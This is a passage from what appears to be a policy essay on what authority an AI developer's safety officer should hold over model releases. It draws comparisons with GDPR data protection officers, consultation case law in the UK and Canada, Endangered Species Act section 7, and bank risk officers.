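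This indirect route gives companies a reason to promise less. In California, a developer that grants its safety officer a concurrence right risks a fine whenever it ignores her, but it can avoid that risk by having no safety officer. A company's lawyers might well advise it to describe her role vaguely. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by setting a minimum, such as requiring every large developer to hear a named safety officer before release and record its reasons if it rejects her advice.

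New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and write more detailed frameworks. The added detail could make it harder for developers to leave open who decides on a release. Kodama and Chen do not mention any requirement to consult a safety officer or obtain the officer's agreement.

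### What twelve developers have promised

The laws let companies decide the safety officer's role, so the companies' frameworks matter a great deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk.

The assessment used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Commitments worded with "may" scored lower than those worded with "will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more then checked the results for consistency. Governance made up a quarter of the total.

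The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Eight of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored 0% for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, although the researchers could not tell whether the officer's role was to make decisions or to challenge them. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for roles that nearly met the criterion.

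The median somewhat overstates the gap, because a standing group can do an officer's job. OpenAI scored 0% for an officer but 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, the highest score for an advisory committee. Few others had an equivalent. Meta and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 25% for their advisory arrangements.

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, because its framework is subject to the company's independent internal audit. Auditors do not decide on releases, but they can check whether the people who decide asked for the approvals they needed. An auditor might have noticed that Microsoft was testing GPT-4 in India without clearance.

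Stelling and colleagues also concluded that "it is not clear who has final decision or veto rights", although ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to proceed. Six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, got 75%, partly for specifying who decides. Both findings can be true because a company can name the person who approves a release without explaining whether anyone else can stop it, which is what matters to a safety officer who disagrees.

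Some smaller or less prominent developers are more specific than the leading ones. Amazon's evaluation team must report a model that exceeds a critical threshold to the senior vice president in charge of developing it, the chief security officer and legal counsel, which gives them a right to notice. Naver gives its board or risk management committee the final decision. NVIDIA's framework mentions risk teams with "the authority and expertise to intervene", which could mean a veto, but it doesn't explain what the teams can do.

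G42 has a management committee made up of its chief responsible AI officer, two other heads of risk and AI responsibility, and its general counsel. It scored 90% on that criterion, while nine companies scored 0%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so this result deserves some caution. They also suggest that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

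A company that copied the best provision on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. The gap was smaller in the other three areas. Companies already know how to appoint a risk officer, even if they may not yet know how to measure the risk of a model escaping control.

The scores measure what companies have published, so a company that scored 0% may still have a capable safety officer whom its framework doesn't mention. Nor does a high score show that the officer is competent or that anyone listens to her. The results are also becoming outdated, because the researchers assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, before the company removed its implied promise to pause, and most of the laws' enforcement powers took effect after the scoring was finished.

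### Who decides at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who reviews the company's decisions. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might review them, including one for artificial general intelligence safety. Version 3.0 replaced these names with an "appropriate governance function". The councils may well still do the same work, but if the company bypassed a member, she could no longer cite the framework to show that it should have consulted her. The new version also lets Google DeepMind justify a release by comparing its added risk with that of competitors' models. At Anthropic, such an argument may need approval from the board and the Trust.

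Meta's framework refers to a specific leadership team and to contributions from leaders in several disciplines. It scored 75% for its procedure for deciding whether to proceed, but it doesn't explicitly provide a way to challenge the decision, and Meta consults outside experts "where relevant". Meta clearly commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta has described. The commitment could therefore cease to apply if a competitor had an equally dangerous model.

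Microsoft is the clearest of the four about who owns the risk. It delegates authority to manage the risk to designated senior executives, the only explicit assignment of risk ownership that Stelling and colleagues found. Microsoft also has a chief responsible AI officer, but they could not establish that officer's responsibilities. Naming an executive as risk owner does not give a safety officer a say in the decision, because the risk owner is the one who makes it.

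xAI is the vaguest. It scored 10% for its procedure for deciding on releases and 0% for reporting risks to senior management. If a risk is "material and unjustifiable", the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", and the framework leaves that judgement to the company. xAI does promise to protect employees who report breaches of the framework. But a framework that requires so little is hard to breach, which limits what that protection is worth to a safety officer who thinks a model should wait.

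Google and xAI have signed the EU Code, so they must give the AI Office a framework that describes how they allocate responsibility for risk. If those descriptions are more precise than the ones Stelling and colleagues scored, European regulators may already know who can stop a release at either company, even though the public does not.

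## Data protection officers: a legal right to advise without deciding

AI laws mostly let developers decide what say a safety officer has. European data protection law is far more specific about a similar post, the data protection officer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires many organisations to appoint an expert who advises on the use of personal data and checks that the organisation obeys the law. The requirement covers all public authorities except courts, as well as companies whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale or handling a lot of sensitive data, such as health records.

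The officer has a consultation right with strong job protection, but she can't stop anything.

### What the officer can insist on

Article 38 of the GDPR requires the organisation to involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue about the protection of personal data. The organisation must also give her the resources to do the job and access to the data and the systems that process it. Article 35 requires it to seek her advice when a planned use of data is risky enough to need a formal impact assessment. Management must therefore consult her even if she has not asked to be involved.

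The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (2016), which Europe's national data protection authorities wrote to explain these rules, recommend asking for the officer's advice from the start. The officer should advise on whether to carry out an assessment, what method and safeguards to use, and whether the conclusions comply with the law, including any conclusion that the project can go ahead. An officer who first sees the assessment when it is finished is too late to advise on most of these questions.

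Management may not tell a data protection officer how to do her work, including what result to reach, how to interpret the law, or whether to contact the regulator. It may not dismiss or penalise her for doing her job, and the Article 29 Working Party counts withholding a promotion, or even threatening to, as a penalty. She reports directly to the highest level of management. If the organisation makes a decision that goes against both the law and her advice, it should let her explain her dissent to top management and to the people making the decision.

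If Larkfield's safety officer had these rights, the chief executive could not order her to call the patch adequate or replace her on the 13th for wanting to wait, but he could still launch on the 15th.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in almost the opposite position, with more power over the decision and a less secure job.

An organisation can still dismiss its data protection officer for reasons other than performing her duties, such as theft or harassment, and the GDPR does not specify how or when it may replace her. An employer who wants to get rid of a difficult officer can therefore look for another reason.

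### Going against the advice

The company may reject the officer's recommendations. Thomas Helbing's *Position of the Data Protection Officer*, a lawyer's commentary on Article 38, describes the officer as an independent adviser and monitor with no right to give instructions to staff or management. The company is responsible for obeying the law and must be able to prove that it does. The officer is not personally liable if the company fails to comply.

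Neither Article 35 nor Article 38 expressly requires an organisation to explain why it rejected the officer's advice. The official guidelines recommend, as good practice, that the organisation document its reasons whenever it disagrees with the officer. Their wording is firmer for impact assessments, where the organisation "should specifically justify in writing" why it did not take the advice into account.

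These are guidelines, so a company that records no reasons has not automatically broken the law. But it may later have to show a regulator that a risky project was lawful, and that will be harder if the file contains the officer's objection and no answer to it. The reasons also belong in the impact assessment, so that anyone who reads the company's case for going ahead learns that its expert disagreed.

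### The case for keeping advice apart from decision

One argument for this arrangement is that it keeps responsibility for the decision with the chief executive. If he needed the officer's signature, he could point to it when something went wrong, and she could reply that she had relied on what his engineers told her.

The other argument against letting the officer decide is that she must keep checking afterwards whether the organisation obeys the law, including on projects she advised on. If she had made the decisions herself, she would be checking her own work.

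The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this problem in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). FC, an employee of the German company X-FAB, chaired its works council, which represents the staff. From 2015 he was also the data protection officer for X-FAB, its parent company and the parent's other German subsidiaries. In December 2017 the companies dismissed him as officer at the request of the data protection regulator in the state of Thuringia. X-FAB argued that the two posts were incompatible. FC sued to keep his position and won in two German courts. X-FAB then appealed to the Federal Labour Court, which asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR.

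Part of the case was about dismissal. German law protected officers more than the GDPR does, because an employer needed "just cause" to remove an officer even for reasons unrelated to the job. Since job protection is meant to preserve an officer's independence, the CJEU allowed this extra protection provided it does not keep someone in the post who can no longer act independently because of a conflict of interests.

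The judges then held that an officer may have other duties, but has a conflict if those duties would lead her to determine "the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because she has to review those objectives and methods independently. National courts must decide each case on its circumstances, including how the company is organised, and the CJEU left it to the German courts to decide whether FC had a conflict.

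The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner states the principle in the title of its commentary, *Don't ask your DPO to set their own homework*.

### Whether an officer can approve a release and still monitor it

*X-FAB* does not settle whether approving a plan counts as determining its objectives and methods. The case was about FC's second job, and nobody had given him the right to approve anything.

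There is a good argument that approval does compromise the officer. Suppose Larkfield's officer has a concurrence right, receives the re-test results on the 21st and signs. Three months later, users find another language in which requests get past the filter. The officer now has to report on whether the safeguards were adequate, after certifying that they were. She may well be honest, but she has a reason to describe the flaw as new rather than as one the tests should have found. The problem is worse if she agreed to the launch in return for a second filter and a slower rollout, because she then helped choose the methods she must now review.

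The contrary view is that approving someone else's plan is different from making it. An officer who can only agree or refuse does not choose what a model is for or how it works. The CJEU found no fundamental incompatibility between the officer's role and other duties. An officer who only advises also has some stake in the outcome, because if she recommends a release and it goes badly, her judgement was wrong too. European regulators also want her to suggest safeguards. Few people conclude that having this stake means she should stop giving advice. Outside data protection, European guidance lets banks give a chief risk officer a veto.

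Refusing approval also creates much less of a conflict than giving it, because if the model stays unreleased, the officer has no launch to defend later. A veto partly avoids the problem, since an officer who stays silent has not certified anything. But after an accident people would ask why she didn't object, which would give her some reason to play down what she missed.

The cautious reading is probably right for data protection officers, and a company that required its officer's approval for each use of data would risk breaking the law. But the ruling does not bind an AI developer when it designs the post of safety officer. A developer that wants its safety officer to have a concurrence right can keep the monitoring independent by giving it to someone else, such as internal audit. This costs more, and it may be hard to find a second group that understands the model well enough to check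 the first group's judgement. Still, because the work can be divided this way, the difficulty of monitoring one's own approvals is a fairly weak reason to let the chief executive release a model over the officer's objection.

### Who answered the 2023 survey

The European Data Protection Board's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024) provides the most extensive evidence on how the officer's rights work in practice. The Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities and replaced the Article 29 Working Party. During 2023, 25 authorities investigated the role of data protection officers, most of them using a shared questionnaire.

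They contacted 42,875 organisations and 19,087 officers, and received replies from 15,108 organisations (about 35%) and 2,382 officers (about 12%). Most of the answers therefore came from employers reporting on whether they had treated their own officers lawfully. The EDPB warned that these employers may have presented themselves favourably.

The methods also varied between countries. Some authorities questioned a handful of organisations in formal investigations, while others sent anonymous questionnaires to thousands. Authorities received between 10 and 10,257 answers each. The EDPB mostly calculated averages and medians from the national percentages, which gives each country equal weight in those figures regardless of how many answers it collected.

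The officers gave a less flattering account than the organisations.

| Average share of respondents | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| The officer is always consulted on data protection issues | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| The officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation follows the officer's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |
| The officer's tasks are clearly set out in writing | 86.4% | 71.4% |

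Most authorities contacted only organisations or only officers, so the two columns largely come from different countries. Some of the gap may therefore reflect real differences between those countries rather than exaggeration by employers.

### What the survey found

The GDPR requires organizations to involve the data protection officer in every data protection issue, but in the median country only 23% of respondents said that the officer was consulted all the time. Another 28% said that the officer was consulted 75% to 99% of the time. The questionnaire did not define what counted as handling an issue, so some respondents may have included matters too trivial to take to an officer. That ambiguity is less likely to explain why only 42% said that the officer always had enough information to do the job.

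Organisations were much more positive about following the advice they did receive. In the median country, 54% said they followed it "very well" and 36% chose "good". Very few said they followed it poorly.

Organisations were less diligent about recording their reasons when they rejected the officer's advice. About 35% said they always did so, and 18% said most of the time. Another 21% did not know or would not answer, which suggests that many of them had no settled practice. Voluntary practice has evidently not made written reasons routine. An AI developer that wants them should make them compulsory and assign someone to check that they exist.

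The findings on independence were mixed. In the median country, 14% of respondents reported that the officer received instructions on how to do her job, which the GDPR forbids, and in eight countries the figure was above 20%. Few respondents reported that officers had lost their jobs or suffered other penalties (0% to 4.35%, depending on the country), but most respondents represented the organisation that would have imposed the penalty.

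Officers often had little direct access to top management. Reporting once or twice a year was the most common arrangement, and on average 17% of respondents said nobody expected the officer to report at all. An annual report would not help Larkfield's officer, whose disagreement with the chief executive has to reach someone within a few days.

Many officers also did work they were supposed to review. In the median country, a third of respondents said the officer drafted or carried out impact assessments, a task the law gives to the organisation. About 17% said the officer took part in decisions on how to process data. The EDPB treated both as possible conflicts of interests, which somewhat supports the cautious reading of *X-FAB*.

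A shortage of staff may often be the cause. Fewer than half of the officers worked full time in the role, and in a small organisation the person who understands impact assessments is likely to end up writing them. Officers in public bodies seemed less well resourced. On average, 91% of respondents thought the officer's resources were sufficient where authorities had questioned only private companies, compared with 66% where they had questioned only public bodies.

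None of this shows whether officers improved decisions. An organisation might follow its officer's advice on fifty consent forms, reject it on one dangerous database, and honestly answer "very well". An officer might also get a high score by recommending only what management was already willing to do. The survey did not examine individual decisions or record the organisations' size or the data they handled, and it had no comparison group of similar organisations without an officer. It can't show how many harmful projects the officers' advice prevented, or how many more a veto would have prevented.

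Ten of the authorities considered their results broadly positive or satisfactory overall, while four judged awareness and compliance to be low or insufficient.

### Fines for involving the officer too late

An organisation that fails in its duties towards the officer can be fined up to €10 million or, if it is a company, up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The clearest example comes from the Netherlands, where the Tax Administration kept a blacklist of people it suspected of fraud. Much of the information was wrong or out of date, and being on the list often had serious consequences. In April 2022 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the Tax Administration €3.7 million for six violations. According to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022), €450,000 of this was for waiting more than a year to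 ask its data protection officer for advice on assessing the list's risks. The authority concluded in its decision that the Tax Administration had not involved the officer properly or in time.

Earlier advice might not have been enough. A draft impact assessment in January 2019 had already found that too many employees could open the list, that the system kept only sparse records of who used it, and that nobody cleared out old entries. The Tax Administration kept the list running, though the government later accepted that these findings should have led it to switch the list off. An officer involved from the start could have taken the matter to top management or to the regulator, but someone would still have had to act on what she told them.

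The regulator was still concerned after the fine. In March 2026 it wrote to the responsible minister about a new assessment of how the Tax Administration organises its privacy work, as part of intensified supervision (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst*, 2026).

Regulators have also acted on conflicts of interest. Norway's authority closely followed the reasoning in *X-FAB* when it imposed a fine of 4 million kroner, according to Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all*. Belgium's authority issued eight decisions about officers between 2020 and 2023, including on conflicts, poor support and failure to involve the officer. By the time of the survey, the Dutch authority had never issued a decision solely about an officer's treatment. It had mostly treated the issue as an aggravating factor or a secondary finding in other cases.

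These cases concern how an organisation treated its officer. Rejecting her advice is not itself a violation, so an organisation that consults her in time and then goes ahead has met its duty to consult. It can still be fined if the project breaks other parts of data protection law, as the blacklist did. That risk gives her advice much of its weight, because a regulator may punish a project she has warned is unlawful. A safety officer at an AI developer in California has less law to cite, since SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a released model may be.

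## Consultation in public law: when advice that does not bind still has force

A data protection officer's advice carries weight partly because a regulator may later punish the project she warned about. Public law, which governs how public bodies make decisions, can give advice force more directly. If a government must consult someone and does so only as a formality, a court can rule that it acted unlawfully and sometimes cancel the decision, even though the government was free to reject all the advice it received. Judges have therefore had to work out what counts as real consultation.

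### The four Gunning requirements

English courts use a test from a 1985 case against the London borough of Brent, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*. Stephen Sedley, a barrister who later became a judge, proposed four requirements for a fair consultation:

- It must take place while the proposal is still at a formative stage.
- The proposer must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently and respond.
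- People must have adequate time to do so.
- The decision-maker must conscientiously take the responses into account.

Lower courts relied on these requirements for decades before the country's highest court approved them, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014) noted. The highest court did so in a dispute over council tax, a local tax on homes.

Until April 2013, central government paid for a scheme that reduced council tax for people on low incomes. It then told each local council to design its own scheme, with 90% of the previous funding. Haringey, another London borough, proposed to cover the shortfall by cutting relief for working-age claimants by 18% to 22%. In its consultation document, Haringey presented the cut as a direct result of the lost funding, and it used a questionnaire to ask residents how to share the cut among claimants. It did not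 mention that it could instead raise council tax, spend less on services or draw on its reserves. Only about 20 of the 1,287 responses suggested any other way to find the money.

In *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court unanimously declared Haringey's consultation unlawful. The council should have briefly described the alternatives and explained why it had rejected them. A council may still consult on the option it prefers. But according to a commentary by Purchase, it must not give the impression that the other options are closed, and it may have to explain why it rejected even the obvious ones if people need that information to express a meaningful view.

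Larkfield's chief executive could easily make Haringey's mistake. Suppose he asks the safety officer, in a form sent on the 12th, which customers should get the model first and how closely to monitor them. She can answer every question, and he can truthfully report that he consulted her about the launch. But the form has no question about waiting for the re-test on the 21st, so he has consulted her only on how to release the model, not on whether to release it.

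The first three Gunning requirements are fairly easy to check from dates and documents. The fourth is much harder to check because it concerns the decision-maker's state of mind. Outsiders can hardly tell a chief executive who reads the officer's memo carefully and rejects it from one who never opens it, unless the chief executive has to write down his reasons.

Not everything in *Moseley* applies to an expert adviser inside a company. Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014) summarises the three purposes of consultation that Lord Wilson identified in the main judgment. Consultation should improve decisions by ensuring that the decision-maker has all the relevant information and has tested it properly, spare people the sense of injustice they would feel if nobody asked them, and respect democratic principle. A safety officer's claim to be heard rests almost entirely on the first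 purpose. She needs less explanation of the alternatives than a Haringey resident did, since she can think of them herself, but more of the underlying evidence.

The judges did not order Haringey to consult again, because they thought this would be disproportionate. When they ruled in October 2014, the new scheme had been running for almost 19 months and two lower courts had ruled for the council. A safety officer who won on the same terms would get a declaration that the company should have consulted her properly, but customers would already have been using the model for a year and a half.

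### Canada's duty to consult Indigenous peoples

Canadian courts have gone further in cases where the harm from a bad decision may be permanent. The Haida people have claimed title to Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off British Columbia, for more than a century. In 1961 the province licensed a forestry company to log part of the islands. Ministers replaced the licence in 1981, 1995 and 2000, and in 1999 approved its transfer to another company, Weyerhaeuser. The Haida did not consent, and had objected since at least 1994. When they sued, their title had not yet been legally recognised, so the province could argue that it had no duty towards an unproven right.

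In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia (Minister of Forests)* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a government must consult as soon as it knows that an Indigenous right may exist and is considering something that might harm it, even if the right has not yet been proven. Otherwise, loggers could cut down the old red cedars while the Haida were still proving their claim to them. The court also held that the province had to consult when it granted or renewed the logging licence, because that was when it made the strategic decisions about the forest.

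How much consultation the government owes depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. If the claim is weak or the harm minor, the government may only have to give notice, disclose information and discuss any concerns. If the claim is strong and money could not make up for the harm, it owes "deep consultation", which may include a formal role in the decision-making process and written reasons showing how the people's concerns affected the outcome.

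An AI developer could use a similar scale, giving its safety officer notice of a minor update and a full hearing with written reasons when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The risk is that the company will classify a dangerous model as a minor update. The Supreme Court of Canada anticipated this problem and expected judges to correct the government if it misjudged the seriousness of the claim or the harm, while deferring to it on whether the consultation process was reasonable. Few developers let anyone outside the product team's chain of command correct a misclassified release.

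The court also held that the government has "no duty to agree", and that Indigenous groups have no veto over the use of land while their claim is unproven. But the government must enter the talks intending to address their concerns substantially, and good faith may require it to change its plans. Indigenous groups may bargain hard, but they must not take unreasonable positions to prevent a decision.

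### How a well-run consultation failed

The Trans Mountain pipeline carries oil from Alberta to the Pacific coast. In 2013 its owner applied to lay about 987 kilometres of new pipe alongside it, which would almost triple its capacity to 890,000 barrels a day. About 34 tankers a month would load at the terminal near Vancouver, up from five. Most of the 500 members of the Tsleil-Waututh Nation live across the water from that terminal, about three kilometres away.

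The federal cabinet approved the project in November 2016. Several First Nations, two cities and two environmental groups challenged the approval, and in August 2018 three appeal judges quashed it. Dawson (2018), in *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)*, gave two reasons. The National Energy Board, the regulator that assessed the project, had wrongly left the extra tanker traffic out of its review, and the government had not adequately consulted the First Nations.

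The government acted in good faith, gave early notice, paid some of the First Nations' costs, extended its own deadline by four months and sent ministers to meetings. It circulated two drafts of its consultation report for comment, wrote a separate appendix for each group and answered requests for information. Dawson accepted all of this and found the design of the consultation process reasonable.

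The Squamish Nation had asked for $293,350 to take part in the regulator's hearings on a technical application of some 15,000 pages. It received $44,270, plus one person's travel costs. Dawson agreed that this constrained the Nation's participation, but she found no proof that it made the whole process unreasonable. A court may therefore not find a consultation unreasonable just because the adviser had too few staff to read the file.

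The consultation failed in its last phase, between February and November 2016, when the First Nations could finally talk to the government directly about the substance of the pipeline project. Most of the officials who met them did little more than record their objections and pass them to the cabinet, and the First Nations received hardly any response. Officials were also unwilling to depart from the regulator's findings, and they wrongly believed that the cabinet could not impose extra conditions on the pipeline company. They disclosed their own view, that the project would not severely affect the First Nations' rights, only two weeks before final responses were due.

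According to the summary in Fasken's *Energy and Indigenous Bulletin* (2018), the First Nations lacked someone with the cabinet's confidence who could discuss changes to the project, at least in principle. This is the most useful part of the ruling for designing a consultation right. A company can hold six meetings with its safety officer and minute them all accurately, but it has not consulted her if its representative has no authority to move the launch date or believes that nobody has.

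Two years earlier, the same court had also quashed the government's approval of the Northern Gateway pipeline for inadequate consultation. OKT Law's *Tsleil-Waututh and TransMountain* calls the government's approach in the two cases essentially the same. That is a little harsh, since Dawson described significant improvements, but the government had evidently improved its paperwork without giving its negotiators any power.

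### The second approval

The judges wanted the government to repair the last phase of consultation, not start again. They thought this "specific and focussed" consultation could be brief. Mondaq's *Federal Court of Appeal Quashes Approval of the Trans Mountain Expansion Project* notes that the project could return to the cabinet only after the government had finished that consultation and made any accommodation.

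The government reopened talks in October 2018 and appointed Frank Iacobucci, a former Supreme Court judge, to oversee them. Senior officials led the new teams, which had a clear mandate to agree to changes where appropriate. Meanwhile, the regulator reconsidered its report. The cabinet approved the pipeline again on 18 June 2019, with amended conditions and new programmes on matters such as marine safety, quieter ships and restoring fish habitat.

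Some of the changes were specific. The Coldwater band worried that the pipeline might contaminate the aquifer that supplies its drinking water. A new condition required the company to justify its route to the regulator using hydrogeological data, according to Fasken's *Second Round of Consultation Sufficient for Trans Mountain Pipeline to Proceed* (2020). Coldwater had wanted more, but the first consultation had not produced such a condition.

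Coldwater, the Squamish, the Tsleil-Waututh and a group of seven Stó:lō villages challenged the second approval too. They argued that they had too little time and that the government could not have had an open mind because it already owned the pipeline. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected their challenge in *Coldwater Indian Band v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2020). The three judges found no evidence that ownership had driven the cabinet's decision. The judges also complained that much of the time had been spent on "unnecessary delay, posturing and insisting on matters of form rather than substance".

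The Federal Court of Appeal asked only whether the cabinet could reasonably conclude that it had fixed the faults found in 2018, not whether the consultation could have been longer or better. The judges reasoned that if courts demanded perfect consultation, anyone who opposed a project could always find a flaw, and the right to be consulted would become a veto. For the same reason, they held that a group may oppose a project uncompromisingly but may not use the consultation tactically to make sure the talks fail before time runs out.

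Canada's highest court declined to hear a further appeal. Leah George-Wilson, chief of the Tsleil-Waututh, said the outcome "reduces consultation to a purely procedural requirement", according to Indigenous Watchdog. She has a point, because the four groups that still objected could not stop the pipeline, and a government that follows the 2020 ruling carefully can probably build most of what it wants. However, Law Times reports that the government invited 129 Indigenous groups to take part, and that more than 120 either supported the project or did not oppose it. That figure would include any group that did not oppose the project because it had given up or could not afford lawyers.

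Still, the duty to consult achieved more than its critics allow. The 2018 ruling left the project without approval for almost ten months, and the government came back with negotiators who could make concessions. The courts had repeatedly said that the right to be consulted was not a veto, but in practice it worked as a temporary one, lasting until the government had listened properly, as judged by a court.

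### Consultation and concurrence under the Endangered Species Act

American wildlife law combines consultation with a concurrence right. Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids federal agencies to carry out, fund or permit anything likely to jeopardise the survival of a protected species or to destroy or damage its critical habitat. An agency that wants to build a dam, for example, must consult an expert body to work out whether the dam would break this rule. It consults the Fish and Wildlife Service about most species and the National Marine Fisheries Service about most sea life.

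The agency first decides whether the dam may affect a protected species. If it concludes there will be no effect, it need not consult anyone. Otherwise, it usually begins with informal consultation, which can be as simple as an exchange of letters and a few phone calls. If the agency then concludes that the dam is not likely to harm the species, and the wildlife service concurs in writing, the process ends.

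Without that letter, the agency must go through formal consultation. This normally takes up to 90 days, after which the service has another 45 to write a biological opinion on whether the dam would jeopardise the species or damage its critical habitat. If it would, the service must suggest any available "reasonable and prudent alternatives". If it would not, but might still kill some animals, the service sets a limit on the harm and conditions for reducing it. The agency makes its decision only after this process ends, and until then it may not commit resources irreversibly in a way that rules out those alternatives. A committee of mostly cabinet-level officials can exempt a project that fails the test, but it has rarely done so.

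The concurrence right therefore lets the service decide whether the project can skip a closer review, but not whether the dam can be built. If the service refuses or doesn't respond, the project goes through that review, so an understaffed service causes delay but not deadlock.

A rule like section 7 of the Endangered Species Act would be sensible for AI releases. In 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-4.1 did not need a full review under its framework. Under such a rule, the company could still have reached that judgement, but a safety officer would have had to agree in writing before the model skipped the review. However, an agency can avoid consultation under section 7 by finding that its project will have no effect, and a product team could do the same by describing a new model as a routine update. The team would need to report those findings to the officer too, or at least let the officer check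 a sample of them.

### Why a formally advisory opinion can coerce

In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the US Supreme Court considered how much power a biological opinion has. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency, runs a network of reservoirs and canals on the border of Oregon and California. In a 1992 biological opinion, the Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that operating the network was likely to jeopardise two endangered species of fish. It proposed that the bureau keep a minimum depth of water in some of the reservoirs, and the bureau agreed.

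Ranchers and irrigation districts, who wanted the water, sued the service. The government argued that they had sued the wrong agency, because the service had only advised and the bureau had made the decision. The justices unanimously disagreed. They accepted that the opinion was advisory in theory, but found that in reality it had a "powerful coercive effect" on the bureau.

Their reasoning turned on what would happen if the bureau rejected the opinion, as it was technically free to do. It would have to explain why it disagreed with the government's own experts, and a court could review the explanation. It would also lose legal protection. The Act makes it an offence for anyone to kill or harm a protected animal without permission, and the opinion included a statement permitting some harm if the bureau kept to its conditions. Without that permission, the bureau and its employees could face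 fines, and the employees could in principle go to prison.

The justices decided only that the ranchers could bring their case, not whether the opinion was wrong. The ranchers thought the service was too cautious, and they could sue it because its advice mattered so much. An adviser with real influence should therefore expect people who want the project to attack her work, as well as people who fear it.

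### 88,290 consultations and two adverse findings

*Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act* (Malcom and Li, 2015) examined every consultation that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from January 2008 to April 2015, to see whether biological opinions, powerful as they are, stop many projects.

| Consultations, January 2008 to April 2015 | Number |
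|---|---|
| All | 88,290 |
| Informal | 81,461 |
| Formal | 6,829 |
| Ending in a finding of jeopardy or damage to critical habitat | 2 |
| Projects stopped or extensively altered because of such a finding | 0 |

About 92% of consultations ended at the informal stage. The service made two adverse findings, about one for every 3,400 formal consultations, and neither stopped a project.

Developers and some politicians had long complained that section 7 obstructs projects. These figures are strong evidence against that, but it is much less clear whether they show that the law protects wildlife. One reading is that consultation has little force because the service avoids adverse findings, knowing that one will start a fight with another agency and perhaps with Congress. On this reading, the service approves nearly everything, perhaps with minor conditions, and species decline as the harm from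 individually tolerable projects adds up.

On the other reading, the threat of an adverse finding changes plans early. An agency that knows what the service will object to reroutes the road, or drops the worst version of the plan, before anyone writes an opinion. The service's suggestions then become part of the proposal that the service approves. *Bennett v. Spear* makes this plausible, because an agency facing such penalties has a strong reason to settle the matter beforehand.

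Both are probably true of some projects, but the counts don't show how many. To find out, someone would have to compare what agencies first proposed with what they finally built, and even this would miss the projects that nobody bothered to propose. The data also leave out consultations with the marine service.

The same caution applies to AI companies. If a safety officer with a concurrence right has never refused a release, she may be a rubber stamp, or the product teams may have learned to fix whatever she would refuse. OpenAI's safety committee formally asked for a delay only twice, by its chairman's account, but it often asked for more data first. To show its officer's influence, a company would do better to publish the changes between its first and last release plans than how often she refused.

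### What gives the duty its force

Section 7 can work as a veto, as Freeman and Rossi observed, because penalties and courts back it. They also discuss memoranda of understanding, signed agreements in which agencies promise to consult one another. These agreements may work well for years, especially between officials who like each other, but courts generally don't enforce them, so an agency that is left out has little recourse. A developer's safety framework is closer to such a memorandum than to section 7.

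A consultation duty has force when the person ignored, or someone on her side, can go to court and the judges have a record of the consultation. In the Trans Mountain case, the government's own documents showed that it had received objections and answered few of them, so its lawyers could not simply assert that it had listened. The court must also be able to impose a burden on the decision-maker. The Canadian government had to reopen negotiations before it could build anything, whereas Haringey carried on with its scheme after losing its case.

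A safety officer inside a private company usually has none of these protections. The Gunning requirements apply to public authorities. Canada's duty to consult binds the government, and in the Haida case the judges ruled that Weyerhaeuser, which held the logging licence, owed no such duty. If Larkfield's chief executive hears his safety officer for five minutes on the evening of the 14th, she can't ask a judge to cancel the launch on the ground that he had already made up his mind. There may be no minutes of the meeting. If Larkfield had promised in its published framework to give her a proper hearing, California might sue the company under SB 53 for breaking that promise, but a penalty would not undo the release.

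Larkfield could create a rough substitute for court oversight by requiring the chief executive to answer the officer's objections in writing, letting the officer take a complaint about the consultation straight to the board, and holding the launch until the board has ruled. The directors would only have to decide whether the chief executive had given the officer the evidence in time, considered waiting for the re-test as a real option, and answered what she said. They would not need to be experts on pathogens to do this, just as the Canadian judges did not need to be experts on pipelines.

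## Bank chief risk officers: independence, escalation and an optional veto

A bank is a private company, like an AI developer, but EU law regulates in some detail how it treats its chief risk officer, the senior manager who heads the department that measures and reports on the bank's risks. In the three lines model, she belongs to the second line and checks colleagues who want to make loans and launch products. EU law gives her access to the board and prevents the chief executive from removing her unilaterally, but it lets each bank decide whether to give her a veto.

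### What the law guarantees

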